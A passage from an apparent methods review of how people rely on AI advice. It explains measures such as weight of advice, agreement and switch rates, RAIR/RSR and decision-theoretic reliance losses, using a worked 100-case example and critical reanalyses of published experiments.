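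An influential earlier paper, *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), seems to reach the opposite conclusion. In the first of its five studies, 361 participants played an admissions officer and used application files to forecast how well business students had done. Before the paid rounds, some participants went through 15 practice cases in which they saw the errors of a statistical model, either alone or alongside their own. The rest saw only their own errors or had no practice. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their earnings in all ten paid rounds, at a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth. The model was more accurate than people in every study, yet participants who had seen it perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the human forecasts. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude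 that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake.

The two results are compatible because the experiments compare different things. Dietvorst and colleagues compared people who had seen the algorithm err with people who had not. Logg and colleagues showed participants no record of the algorithm's errors. They also point out that Dietvorst's participants who had not seen the algorithm err chose it more often than the human. People may therefore begin with high expectations of an algorithm and lower them sharply once they see it make mistakes.

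The form of the answer also differs. Someone who would give an algorithm a weight of 0.4 and a human advisor 0.3 shows algorithm appreciation in Logg's design. If she had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and her own, she might well keep her own, since it still has a weight of 0.6, and this would look like aversion. Logg and colleagues found that the preference for the algorithm weakened when the alternative was the participant's own estimate instead of another person's. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst and his co-authors report that people will use an algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. Weight-of-advice experiments always let people do this, so their results are a better guide to settings where users can adjust an AI's number than to settings where they must accept or reject it.

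### Recent experiments with AI advice

Liu and Sinchaisri's experiment is one of the few recent ones to report weights for AI advice. The average weights were 0.38 and 0.41 for AI and 0.44 for a human expert. These averages show no sign of algorithm appreciation, but they are not evidence against it either, because everyone saw the sources in the same order and on different tasks, so the effect of the label can't be separated from the effects of task and practice. Participants also learned the true outcome after each of these rounds, so they could see the AI err. The experimenters supplied the advice themselves instead of using a working AI system, so the results measure how people respond to the label "AI", not to the quality of any model.

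The experiment is more informative about how people use advice from two AI advisors. In rounds with both, the fitted weights were 0.37 for the workplace AI, 0.28 for the personal AI and 0.35 for the person's own initial forecast. Liu and Sinchaisri also tested advice that takes effort to get. In some rounds, participants could see the personal AI's forecast only if they typed in a code within a few seconds. They obtained the forecast in 51% of rounds when the code had four characters and in 25% when it had ten, and 20 of the 69 participants never obtained it. If people give advice a weight of 0.4 when they see it but look at it only half the time, its average weight over all cases is 0.2. Experiments that always display the advice don't measure how often people would choose to look at it.

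Other recent work on how people respond to AI and human sources has mixed results and mostly does not compute weights. A summary of the symposium at which Helmer and colleagues presented their meta-analysis mentions further evidence of algorithm appreciation, both for algorithmic advice and for advice that combines human and algorithmic estimates. *In Praise of Computation* reports that people who had to choose between a human and an algorithm as the decision-maker were about equally divided. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* reports that advice on whether to push a stranger to his death to save others had about the same influence whether participants thought it came from ChatGPT or from a moral advisor. Those judgments were yes-or-no, so reliance on the advice should be measured by agreement and switch rates instead of weights.

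Weight of advice can also be hard to compute when the advice comes from a conversation with a language model. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations but neither changes incentivised behaviour* (2026), participants decided how much money to donate to charity after chatting with a language model, chatting with a human advisor or getting no advice. They preferred the model's advice to the human's, but donations did not differ between the three groups. When the researchers gave the model the same decision directly, it donated the full £97 in all 20 attempts. That figure should not be used as the advice in the formula, because the model's answer in isolation was not a reliable guide to what it advised in conversation. An experimenter would instead have to find a specific amount that the model recommended in each conversation, and some conversations may not contain one.

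## Agreement and switch rates for choices between options

For choices between options, two rates take the place of the weight of advice:

agreement rate = final answers that match the AI's advice / all cases

switch rate = changes from a different initial answer to the AI's answer / cases in which the initial answer differed from the AI's

Researchers can calculate the agreement rate in any design, but the switch rate requires a sequential design or an estimate from a control group. Raees and Papangelis found each rate in eight of the 22 studies they reviewed. Both are probably more common in the wider field, because the review excluded studies that measured reliance only with such counts.

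### A worked example

Suppose a person answers 100 yes-or-no questions, sees the AI's answer to each one, and then gives her final answer. Her first answers are right in 65 cases, and the AI's are right in 80. Their answers match in 59 cases, where both are right or both are wrong, and differ in the other 41. She switches to the AI's answer in 18 of those 41 cases and never changes an answer that matches the AI's.

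| Who is right at first | Cases | Switches to the AI | Final answer right | Final answer matches the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 52 | 0 | 52 | 52 |
| Only the AI | 28 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Only the person | 13 | 4 | 9 | 4 |
| Neither | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Total | 100 | 18 | 75 | 77 |

With the AI she gets 75% right, 10 points more than she gets alone and 5 points less than she would have gotten by copying the AI every time. Her agreement rate is 77% and her switch rate is 18/41, or 44%.

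With more than two options, she and the AI can both be wrong and still disagree. If they had chosen different answers in 4 of the 7 cases in which neither was right, there would have been 45 initial disagreements. She could also change from her first answer to a third option, but the switch rate does not include these changes because it counts only changes to the AI's answer.

### Agreement that existed before the advice

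Of the 77 final answers that match the AI's, 59 matched it before she saw the advice. Had she ignored the AI completely, her agreement rate would still have been 59%. This minimum depends on how accurate the two parties are. If the person is right with probability p, the AI is right with probability a, and their errors are independent, the expected initial agreement in a yes-or-no task is

p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − a)

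In this example, that is 0.65 × 0.80 + 0.35 × 0.20 = 0.59. For a specialist who is right 90% of the time without the AI, it is 0.90 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.74. The table compares the person in the example with two such specialists, one who ignores the AI and one who switches in 11 of her 26 disagreements with it.

| | Initial agreement | Agreement rate | Switches, share of all cases | Switches, share of disagreements |
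|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person in the example | 59% | 77% | 18% | 44% |
| Specialist who ignores the AI | 74% | 74% | 0% | 0% |
| Specialist who sometimes switches | 74% | 85% | 11% | 42% |

The specialist who ignores the AI has an agreement rate almost as high as that of the person who switches to its advice in nearly half of her disagreements with it. Experimenters who compare doctors with students, or an accurate AI with a poor one, therefore cannot treat a difference in agreement as a difference in reliance. They can do so when randomly assigned groups judge the same cases with the same advice, because the groups' initial agreement with the AI should then be about equal.

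### Counting switches

The last two columns of the table differ only in the denominator. The second specialist switches in 11% of all cases, much less than the 18% for the person in the example, but the two switch in nearly the same share of disagreements (42% and 44%). Only the share of disagreements measures how they respond when the AI contradicts them. The share of all cases can never exceed the initial disagreement rate, which is 41% in the example, but it is still useful for estimating how many decisions an AI would change in practice.

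Published figures use both denominators. Fogliato and colleagues reported changes in either direction as a share of all cases, and their figure was little more than half the switch rate. Raees and Papangelis describe the switch rate as a percentage of decisions in their main text, but divide by initial disagreements in their appendix. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) defines the switch rate as how often users change their initial decision to match the AI, which fits either denominator.

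The switch rate is calculated only from disagreements, so it uses fewer cases. If one participant disagrees with the AI twice and switches both times, and another disagrees 20 times and switches 4 times, the average of their switch rates is 60%, but together they switched in only 27% of disagreements (6 of 22). A participant who never disagrees has no switch rate and is left out of the average.

Like the agreement rate, the switch rate does not show whether following the advice helped. In the worked example, 14 switches corrected a mistake and 4 introduced one, which raised accuracy from 65% to 75%. Accuracy would have been 83%, higher than the AI's, if all 18 switches had corrected mistakes, and 57% if 5 had corrected mistakes and 13 had introduced them. In all three cases, the agreement rate is 77% and the switch rate is 44%. To distinguish these cases, an experimenter has to separate the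 disagreements by who was right at first, as relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR) do.

### How the two rates came into use

*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) used both rates in three large experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The paper calls the rates measures of trust, although both measure behaviour. In a sequential design, participants predicted whether people at speed-dating events would want to see their partner again.

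The first experiment tested whether people follow a model more when they are told it is accurate. Each of the 1,994 participants was told that the model had been right in 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of earlier cases, or was given no figure. Yin and colleagues had built four models with these accuracies, so the figures were true. But the models made identical predictions for the 40 dates in the experiment, so the groups differed only in what they had been told. Participants who were told the model was 90% or 95% accurate followed it more often than the others.

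Halfway through, participants saw their own accuracy so far and the model's, which was 80% in every group. The stated accuracy still had an effect after this feedback, but the share of variation it explained fell from 3.6% to 0.7% for agreement rates and from 6.1% to 1.4% for switch rates. The effect was probably weaker on agreement rates because they also vary with how often people's initial answers matched the model's.

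A random subset of participants earned ten cents for each right answer on top of the flat $1.50, which could more than triple their pay. The bonus had no detectable effect on the agreement rate or the switch rate. Flat pay may therefore distort measured reliance less than one might fear, at least when the sums are this small.

In the second experiment, with 757 new participants, the model was right in either 55% or 100% of the cases before the feedback. The stated accuracy (60% or 90%) still affected people's reliance on the model after they had seen it get every case right, but had no detectable effect after they had seen it get only 55% right. The third experiment, with 1,042 participants, varied the model's accuracy in the first half and then gave everyone identical predictions in the second. People relied more on the model if it had been more accurate in the first half. Among those told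 that the model was 50% accurate, this difference was only just significant in the agreement rates (p = 0.032) but highly significant in the switch rates (p = 3.4 × 10⁻⁹).

Because a single accuracy figure is the same for every case, it doesn't help people decide which recommendations to doubt, but a confidence score for each recommendation might. *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) cites an experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) as showing that such scores affect how much people rely on a model.

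Lu and Yin studied what people do when they have no information about a model's accuracy. They suspected that people judge a model by how often it agrees with them on cases they feel sure about. In a pilot study, they found 20 speed-dating cases in which people were confident and at least 80% gave the same answer, which was sometimes wrong. They set the model's predictions to match the majority in 40%, 70% or 100% of these cases. To keep the model's accuracy at 70% at all three levels of agreement, every time they made it contradict a majority that was right, they also made it contradict one that was wrong.

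The 301 participants next judged ten cases in which people were typically unsure, and here the model's predictions were the same for everyone. Those who had seen the model agree with them most often now followed it more than those who had seen it agree least. The difference was 0.34 standard deviations in agreement rate and 0.49 in switch rate. The increase appeared both when the model was right and when it was wrong. Participants had treated agreement as a sign of accuracy, although all three versions were equally accurate. (The test of switching towards right predictions covers only 298 people, presumably because three never disagreed with one.)

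In a second experiment, with 466 people, participants were told before the last ten cases that the model had been right 50% or 80% of the time. Their reliance then depended mostly on that figure, and earlier agreement with the model no longer had much influence. In a third experiment, the model's disagreement on cases people felt sure about reduced their reliance only if it had mostly agreed with them on other such cases.

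Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, had 240 people judge used-car prices with an AI that combined separate assessments of the photographs and the technical specifications. Some participants saw only the combined advice, and others also saw the two assessments. The AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed. Seeing the assessments made people follow the advice more when the two agreed, but made no difference when they disagreed. Reporting only how often people followed the advice would show the greater reliance but not that it extended to the AI's mistakes.

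### Reported trust and observed behaviour

Yin and colleagues also asked participants to rate their trust in the model from one to ten, and the ratings showed much the same pattern as the agreement and switch rates. But group averages can rise together even if the participants who report the most trust are not the ones who follow the model most.

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) compared individuals' trust in an AI with their use of its predictions. The 208 participants each saw eight factual claims with an AI's verdict, which was wrong half the time, and could open two documents of evidence. For each claim, they chose either to use the AI's prediction or to do more research. Afterwards they filled in a trust questionnaire. The correlation between trust and the share of predictions used was 0.425, so trust accounted for about 18% of the variation between people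 in that share. If both measures follow a normal distribution, the more trusting of two randomly chosen participants would also use the AI more in about 64% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

The paper also reports negative correlations for each of its three experimental groups (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35). These are hard to reconcile with a clearly positive overall correlation, because the groups did not differ detectably in trust or in use of the AI. Their average is −0.29, exactly the overall correlation Warren and colleagues report between trust and use of the evidence, so these figures may have been printed in the wrong place.

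Even if 0.425 is right, it doesn't show that trust made people rely on the AI. Participants gave no initial answers, so someone who already believed a claim was false and saw the AI reject it would count as using the prediction. Lu and Yin's experiment shows that people also trust a model more when it agrees with them. Agreement could therefore have produced both the higher trust and the higher use.

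A correlation with the switch rate would at least exclude cases in which people agreed with the AI from the start. Tsuchiya and Baba asked people how intelligent the AI seemed, and the answers did not correlate significantly with switching in any of their three groups of 26 to 30 people. A true correlation of 0.425 would fail to reach significance in nearly four out of ten samples of that size, but rarely in three in a row. The link with switching may therefore be weaker than 0.425, though Tsuchiya and Baba did not ask how much people trusted the AI.

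Attitudes are somewhat related to behaviour even when the advice is a text instead of a choice. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), people wrote plans and could ask a language model for advice. Their plans were closer to the model's text if they had more confidence in the model, and further from it if they had more confidence in themselves. Of the plans written after asking for advice, 53% were more than 80% similar to the model's, compared with 5% of those written by people who had declined it. The 5% is the equivalent of initial agreement in a choice task.

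Asking people what they relied on gives yet another result. For each claim, Warren's participants marked what they had based their decision on. They named the AI's verdict in 41% of decisions and the evidence in 68%, but they chose the AI's prediction in 55%. Some may have accepted the prediction after finding that the evidence supported the verdict, and so truthfully marked only the evidence. This is plausible because 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim.

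## Scores that ask whether reliance was appropriate

To distinguish switches that correct a mistake from switches that introduce one, an experimenter has to compare the initial answer, the advice and the final answer with the correct answer. Each can be right or wrong, so there are eight possible patterns.

### Eight patterns and three ways to label them

The simplest scheme ignores the person's initial answer and counts following wrong advice as over-reliance, rejecting right advice as under-reliance, and everything else as appropriate. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *Should I Follow AI-based Advice?*, proposed RAIR and RSR, which leave out every case in which the person and the AI initially agreed. Federico Cabitza and his co-authors label all eight patterns to measure "technology dominance", the extent to which an AI changes people's decisions for better or worse. Casolin,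 Salim and Newell (2024) compare the three schemes in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*. The table follows their comparison and adds case counts from the 100-case example.

| Initial answer | Advice | Final answer | Cases | Over- and under-reliance | RAIR and RSR | Technology dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | wrong | 7 | over-reliance | left out | detrimental reliance |
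| wrong | wrong | right | 0 | appropriate | left out | beneficial under-reliance |
| wrong | right | wrong | 14 | under-reliance | incorrect self-reliance | detrimental self-reliance |
| wrong | right | right | 14 | appropriate | correct AI reliance | beneficial over-reliance |
| right | wrong | wrong | 4 | over-reliance | incorrect AI reliance | detrimental over-reliance |
| right | wrong | right | 9 | appropriate | correct self-reliance | beneficial self-reliance |
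| right | right | wrong | 0 | under-reliance | left out | detrimental under-reliance |
| right | right | right | 52 | appropriate | left out | beneficial reliance |

In the dominance scheme, "over-reliance" means changing to the AI's answer, so it can be beneficial. The first two schemes give four rates:

over-reliance = wrong recommendations followed / all wrong recommendations = 11/20 = 55%

under-reliance = right recommendations rejected / all right recommendations = 14/80 = 17.5%

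RAIR = changes to the AI's right answer / cases in which only the AI was right at first = 14/28 = 50%

RSR = right answers kept / cases in which only the person was right at first = 9/13 = 69%

An over-reliance of 55% suggests that this person usually follows the AI's wrong advice, while an RSR of 69% suggests that she usually resists it. The scores differ because over-reliance counts the 7 cases in which her initial answer and the AI's advice were both wrong, and RSR leaves them out. Without those cases, over-reliance is 4/13, or 31%, which is 100% minus RSR. Under-reliance looks mild at 17.5% because its denominator includes the 52 cases in which both were right. She still rejected half the advice that could have corrected her.

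Schemmer and colleagues exclude cases where the person's initial answer matches the AI's, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on herself. But a doctor who sees the AI confirm her wrong diagnosis may stop looking for the right one, and neither RAIR nor RSR measures that harm.

Cabitza's group expresses the same behaviour as odds ratios. If N is the number of cases, h the number of harmful switches and k the number of right answers kept against wrong advice, then

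automation bias = [h/(N − h)] / [k/(N − k)]

In the example, this is (4/96)/(9/91), or 0.42. A value above 1 means people gave up a right answer more often than they kept it. The matching score for right advice, self-anchoring bias, compares missed corrections with accepted ones. It is 1 here because there are 14 of each.

Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, in *Under what influence* (2026), prefer these ratios to RAIR and RSR partly because the ratios use all N cases, which should make the estimates more precise. But N hardly affects the result. The plain ratio of 4 to 9 is 0.44, and including the 87 other cases changes it only to 0.42. With the variance formula that Cabitza's group uses, the 95% interval runs from about 0.13 to 1.4, which is too wide to show whether she resists wrong advice more often than she follows it. The paper also equates an automation bias of 1 with an RSR of 0, but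 its own formula gives an RSR of 50%.

### Do explanations improve the scores?

Designers often add explanations to AI advice hoping people will spot its mistakes, but explanations might instead make all advice more persuasive. RAIR and RSR can help distinguish these effects. Schemmer and colleagues argue that if a change to the system raises RAIR and lowers RSR, people are simply following the AI more.

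Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, ran an experiment with 200 people from the recruitment platform Prolific and analysed data from 199. Each participant judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, then saw the AI's verdict and could revise the answer. For a randomly chosen half, the screen also highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI. Participants earned 12 cents for each right answer on top of a base payment, and got no feedback after two practice reviews. The AI's general accuracy was about 86%, but the researchers picked the 16 reviews so that it was wrong about 8.

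| | Advice only | Advice with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| RSR | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Initial accuracy | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Final accuracy | 53.9% | 56.3% |

The rise in RAIR was borderline (p = 0.05), and the fall in RSR was not significant (p = 0.54). The test statistic for RSR implies a 95% interval of roughly −10 to +5 points for the change, so RSR may have fallen as much as RAIR rose. The results therefore don't support Schemmer and colleagues' argument that the explanations did more than increase reliance because RSR would otherwise have fallen significantly.

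The accuracy figures are better evidence. Because the AI was right only half the time, following it more often, regardless of whether its advice was right, would not have helped. Yet accuracy rose by 2.5 points after advice with explanations and fell by 1.6 points after advice alone (p = 0.02). The group with explanations started lower, which explains part of that difference, and the two groups' final accuracies did not differ significantly.

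In the group without explanations, people switched in 28% of the cases in which the AI was wrong and they were right, which gives an RSR of 72%. They switched in 30% of the cases in which the AI was right and they were wrong. The paper also treats their RSR as a sign that they could recognize wrong advice, but they could barely tell the two kinds of cases apart, and the score was high only because they seldom switched. With explanations, the figures were 31% and 39%, a sign that people could tell the cases apart to some extent. Anyone who switches at random will on average have a RAIR and an RSR that add to 100%, so neither score means much without the other. The 2022 paper instead set a separate chance threshold for each score, which is correct only for someone who switches in half of all disagreements.

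Later results are less favourable to explanations. In an experiment with 274 participants, Casolin and colleagues compared plain advice with three styles of explanation: highlighting the features behind a prediction, showing similar examples, and doing both. None improved any form of reliance. The two styles with examples were associated with more reliance on wrong advice, although they seemed to make the predictions easier to understand. Casolin and colleagues also report that Cabitza's group applied its dominance measures to four earlier studies and found that people shown explanations gave in to wrong advice more, with mixed results for right advice.

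### What else moves the scores

In the example, RSR depends on only 13 of the 100 cases. With 28 decisions per person, which is typical of such experiments, each participant would have three or four such cases. A participant with three can only score 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. Schemmer's choice of reviews made these cases more common, but each participant would still have had only about four for each score. This choice also meant that participants received advice from an AI that performed much worse than the one the researchers had built, so the measured level of reliance may not apply to that AI in ordinary use.

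Each person's score is also calculated from a different set of cases. A specialist gets fewer cases wrong than a student, but those cases are probably harder, and she may also find it hard to judge the AI's answers to them. Her RAIR could therefore be lower than the student's even if she would use the advice better on any given case. Similarly, if an improved AI no longer makes obvious mistakes, the remaining ones are harder to catch, and RSR may fall even though people are as careful as before.

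Nor do the two scores by themselves show which of two systems is better. As long as nobody abandons an answer that the AI shares, they determine accuracy in a yes-or-no task as follows:

final accuracy = initial accuracy + (share of cases in which only the AI was right × RAIR) − (share in which only the person was right × (1 − RSR))

For the person in the example, that is 65% + 14% − 4% = 75%. If an explanation raises RAIR by 10 points and lowers RSR by 15, her accuracy rises by 0.28 × 10 − 0.13 × 15, or about 0.9 points. A specialist who uses the same AI might be right in 90% of cases alone. If her errors and the AI's are independent, only the AI is right in 8% of cases and only the specialist in 18%, so the same explanation lowers her accuracy by 1.9 points. If one kind of mistake does more harm than the other, as when missing a fracture is worse than ordering an unnecessary scan, the weighting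 has to reflect that too.

Schemmer and colleagues (2023) avoid this problem by calling reliance appropriate only if it produces complementarity. Neither of their groups met that standard. Under this definition, whether reliance was appropriate depends on accuracy, while RAIR and RSR help to explain the result.

### How agreement limits accuracy

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, worked out what the agreement rate implies about accuracy when nobody has recorded an initial answer. In the 100-case example, the AI's accuracy of 80% and the agreement rate of 77% would allow a final accuracy of anything from 57%, if all 23 rejections were of right advice, to 97%, if 20 of them were of wrong advice. In general, if the AI's accuracy is a and the agreement rate is g, with g between 1 − a and a, then

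a + g − 1 ≤ final accuracy ≤ 1 − a + g

If g is higher than a, the upper limit is 1 + a − g. Schoeffer and colleagues measure the quality of reliance by where a person's accuracy falls within this range, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. The person in the example has an accuracy of 75%, so her quality of reliance is (75 − 57)/(97 − 57), or 0.45.

To do better than the AI, people must reject more wrong recommendations than right ones. An AI that is right 80% of the time makes 20 mistakes in 100 cases, so someone who rejects 40 or more recommendations can't beat it, even if they reject all 20 wrong ones. The agreement rate must therefore exceed 2a − 1, where a is the AI's accuracy. That is 60% for this AI and 80% for one that is right 90% of the time.

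Opposite behaviour can also produce the same accuracy. In one of Schoeffer's hypothetical cases, an AI is right 70% of the time, and people who can't tell good advice from bad follow it half the time, which makes them 50% accurate. One kind of explanation reduces agreement to 30%, and people follow only correct advice. Another raises agreement to 90%, and people reject only correct advice. Accuracy rises to 60% in both cases, so an experimenter who reported only accuracy would call the explanations equally good. The quality of reliance is 1 for the first explanation and 0 for the second.

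A quality score, however, must be compared with the score expected by chance. With the AI in the example, someone who follows advice at random has an expected score of 0.23 if they follow it in 77% of cases and 0.5 if they follow it in half. Schoeffer and colleagues recommend the score for comparing studies that used different AIs, but this is safe only if each study's result is first compared with its own chance level.

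Luck can also look like complementarity when there are few cases. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that if an AI is right in 7 of 10 cases and a person follows it in 7 of the 10, chosen at random, the person has an 18% chance of being more accurate than the AI. If the AI is right in 60 of 100 cases and the person follows it in 95, again chosen at random, the chance is 31%.

Schoeffer and colleagues define over-reliance as an agreement rate above the AI's accuracy and under-reliance as one below it, because perfect accuracy is possible only when the two are equal. By this definition, the person in the example slightly under-relies (77% against 80%), although her over-reliance is 55% when scored case by case. The definition can also suggest the wrong remedy. In an experiment by Liu, Lai and Tan that Schoeffer and colleagues reanalyse, participants shown one type of explanation agreed with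 an AI in 85.9% of cases. The AI was correct in about 67.4% of cases, so they count as over-relying. But their accuracy was 61.5%, slightly lower than the 62.5% expected if they had followed the same share of advice at random. Unless they could learn to recognize the AI's mistakes, they would do better to follow it every time.

### Influence on doctors' diagnoses

Campagner and colleagues criticize RAIR and RSR because they use so few cases, and propose a single score of appropriate reliance that includes initial agreement. It counts helpful switches and justified refusals to switch. When the person and the AI initially agree, it also counts right answers if the person became more confident after seeing the advice, and wrong answers if the person became less confident. The score is this total divided by the number of recommendations.

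In the 100-case example, the 14 helpful switches and 9 justified refusals contribute 23 percentage points to her score. The 59 cases of initial agreement can add 0 to 59 more, depending on how her confidence changed, so the same answers could give her a score from 23% to 82%.

Two further measures correct for chance:

appropriate influence = 1 − (1 − appropriate reliance) / (1 − appropriate reliance expected by chance)

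influence index = chance-corrected agreement with the AI after advice − the same before advice

The influence index measures how far people moved towards the AI, whether or not it was right. If the person in the example and the AI each give both possible answers equally often, they will agree by chance in half the cases. Her initial agreement of 59% becomes (59 − 50)/50, or 0.18, and her final agreement of 77% becomes 0.54. The index is the difference, 0.36.

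Campagner and colleagues applied these measures to four sequential experiments in which doctors read endoscopy videos, spinal X-rays, heart traces (ECGs) or knee MRI scans. They report 330 clinicians in total, but the four groups they describe add up to 314, with 274 in the endoscopy experiment and only seven in the X-ray one.

| | Endoscopy | X-ray | ECG | MRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
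| Automation bias | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Self-anchoring bias | 1.90 | 0.20 | 0.96 | 6.94 |
| Appropriate reliance | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| Appropriate influence | −0.05 | −0.22 | 0.04 | −0.59 |
| Influence index | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.00 |

The agreement rates for X-rays and MRI scans are almost the same, but the orthopaedists moved considerably towards the AI and the radiologists hardly at all. Campagner and colleagues conclude that the radiologists ignored right advice too often, and suggest a campaign to inform them of the technology's potential. Yet the radiologists were right in 79% of cases on their own, and the AI in 80%. If their errors were independent, the AI would have been right in only about 52% of their disagreements. Keeping their own answers would then have lowered the radiologists' accuracy very little, even though it gave them by far the highest self-anchoring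 bias of the four groups.

Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini analysed the same experiments in *Calibrating Reliance*, splitting the endoscopy cases into three sets. On average, doctors switched in 28% of disagreements, ranging from 13% for MRI scans to 44% for X-rays. The paper concludes that rejecting right advice is a bigger problem among doctors than accepting wrong advice.

The two papers use the same formula for appropriate reliance but report different scores for the ECG experiment, 0.52 in Campagner's paper and 0.17 in Cabitza's. On the rating scale in Cabitza's paper, the first would be "very good" and the second "insufficient". Neither paper explains the difference, but missing confidence ratings may be the reason, since Cabitza and colleagues pool confidence data from every set except the ECGs. Campagner's figures imply that doctors and AI initially agreed on 69% of the ECGs. Counting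 half of those cases as appropriate would add about 0.35 to the score, enough to account for the whole difference.

### Sensible decisions that turn out wrong

All the case-by-case scores depend on outcomes, so following advice that was probably right counts as a mistake whenever the advice turns out wrong. In the 100-case example, the AI is right in 28 of the 41 initial disagreements, or 68%. Suppose nothing in the cases or the advice helps the person tell which 28 those are. Her best policy is then to accept the AI's answer every time, which would raise her accuracy from 75% to 80%. Her RAIR would be 100%, but her RSR would fall from 69% to 0%, and her over-reliance would rise from 55% to 100%. Thirteen of her decisions would count as errors, even though she made the best available choice in all 41 disagreements.

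Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge part of this. They distinguish systematic errors, which people can learn to recognize, from random ones, which they cannot. They write that if all errors are random, people should always follow whichever party is more accurate. They therefore intend their scores for tasks with a substantial share of systematic errors, and accept that random errors will lower them. But an experimenter seldom knows which errors a participant could have detected, so a low RSR may reflect careless participants or mistakes that nobody could have caught. Guo and colleagues' decision-theoretic framework avoids this problem by comparing people with a rational decision-maker who has the same information.

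## Separating how much people rely from when they rely

People can misuse advice by following it too often or too seldom, or by following it in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues separate these two problems by comparing people with an imaginary rational decision-maker. This decision-maker sees the case, the person's initial answer and the AI's advice. It knows how often the person and the AI are each right in cases that look like this one, but it doesn't know the correct answer.

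### Adding a flag to the 100-case example

A rational decision-maker can do better than always following the person or always following the AI only if something visible shows when each is more likely to be right. Suppose the screen flags unusual cases in the 100-case example. The person and the AI initially disagree in 41 cases, 11 of which are flagged.

| Initial disagreements | Cases | Only the AI right | Only the person right |
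|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 11 | 3 | 8 |
| Not flagged | 30 | 25 | 5 |

In the other 59 cases the two agree, which gives 52 right answers whichever party she follows. Guo and colleagues compare four scores:

| Score | How to reach it | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Rational baseline | always use the better single source, here the AI | 80 |
| Rational benchmark | keep the person's answer in flagged disagreements, take the AI's in the rest | 52 + 8 + 25 = 85 |
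| Best score at the person's reliance level | follow the AI in 18 disagreements, all unflagged | 77 |
| Observed score | what the person did | 75 |

The third score depends on how often the person followed the AI, which was in 18 of the 41 disagreements, a reliance level of 44%. A rational decision-maker limited to following the AI 18 times would do so only in unflagged cases, where the AI is right 25 times in 30, and would get 15 of those 18 right on average. The person's own answers would be right in 2 of the 12 remaining unflagged cases and in 8 of the flagged ones, so the third score is 52 + 15 + 2 + 8 = 77.

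The benchmark is 5 points above the baseline, which is the most that anyone could gain by combining the two sources instead of always using the better one. Guo and colleagues express both losses as multiples of this gain:

reliance loss = (benchmark − best score at the person's reliance level) / (benchmark − baseline) = (85 − 77)/5 = 1.6

discrimination loss = (best score at the person's reliance level − observed score) / (benchmark − baseline) = (77 − 75)/5 = 0.4

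Complementarity requires the two losses to add up to less than 1. Here they add up to 2, so she does worse than the AI alone.

Most of her loss comes from following the AI too rarely. The rational decision-maker follows it in 30 of the 41 disagreements, or 73%. By the decision-theoretic definition she under-relies, although case-by-case scoring gave her an over-reliance of 55%. Guo and colleagues argue that published studies contain the same contradiction. When people with an AI do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, it seems they should follow it more, but case-by-case scoring often attributes most of their loss to accepting wrong advice.

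She would gain 2 points if she made the same number of switches but chose the cases perfectly, and 8 more if she also followed the AI in all the other unflagged cases. Guo and colleagues suggest that people who misjudge how good an AI is may need to see its accuracy on earlier cases, while people who follow it in the wrong cases may need better information about each case or a stronger incentive to study it. They accept that most interventions will affect both losses.

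Measuring losses in points rather than in reliance levels also shows whether a deviation matters. If the person and the AI were equally likely to be right in every disagreement, following the AI in 44% of them would be as accurate as following it in 73%. The same calculation works for any payoff, so an experimenter can weight some mistakes more heavily than others.

A low discrimination loss doesn't prove that someone can tell good advice from bad. Someone who never follows the AI (scoring 65) or always follows it (scoring 80) has a discrimination loss of zero, because they never choose which advice to follow. Someone who follows the AI in 30 disagreements picked at random would score 76 on average, almost the same as the person in the example, but the whole shortfall of 9 points would be discrimination loss. She does show some discrimination, since 18 switches picked at random would have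 given her about 72.

### Estimating what a rational person would do

In a real experiment, nobody knows the exact probability that the AI is right in a given kind of case. If the visible information is as simple as a flag, experimenters can estimate this probability by counting how often the AI is right with and without the flag. But every hotel review or exam question is different, so there may be no similar cases to count.

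Guo and colleagues therefore calculate an upper and a lower bound for the benchmark. For the upper bound, they treat each distinct case as its own category, so the rational decision-maker in effect picks whichever answer turned out to be right. In the 100-case example, this raises the benchmark from 85 to 93 and the best score at the person's reliance level from 77 to 83. The available gain is now 13 points, so the reliance loss is 10/13, or 0.77, and the discrimination loss is 8/13, or 0.62. Her behaviour is the same, but much more of her loss now looks like poor discrimination, because the calculation counts errors that nobody could have foreseen against her.

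For the lower bound, Guo and colleagues group similar cases, find the better source for each group, and check the result on data they had set aside. Sorting the example by flag is one such grouping. Groups that are too broad hide information that people could have used. Guo and colleagues used the upper bound for their main results and report that the lower bound led to the same conclusions.

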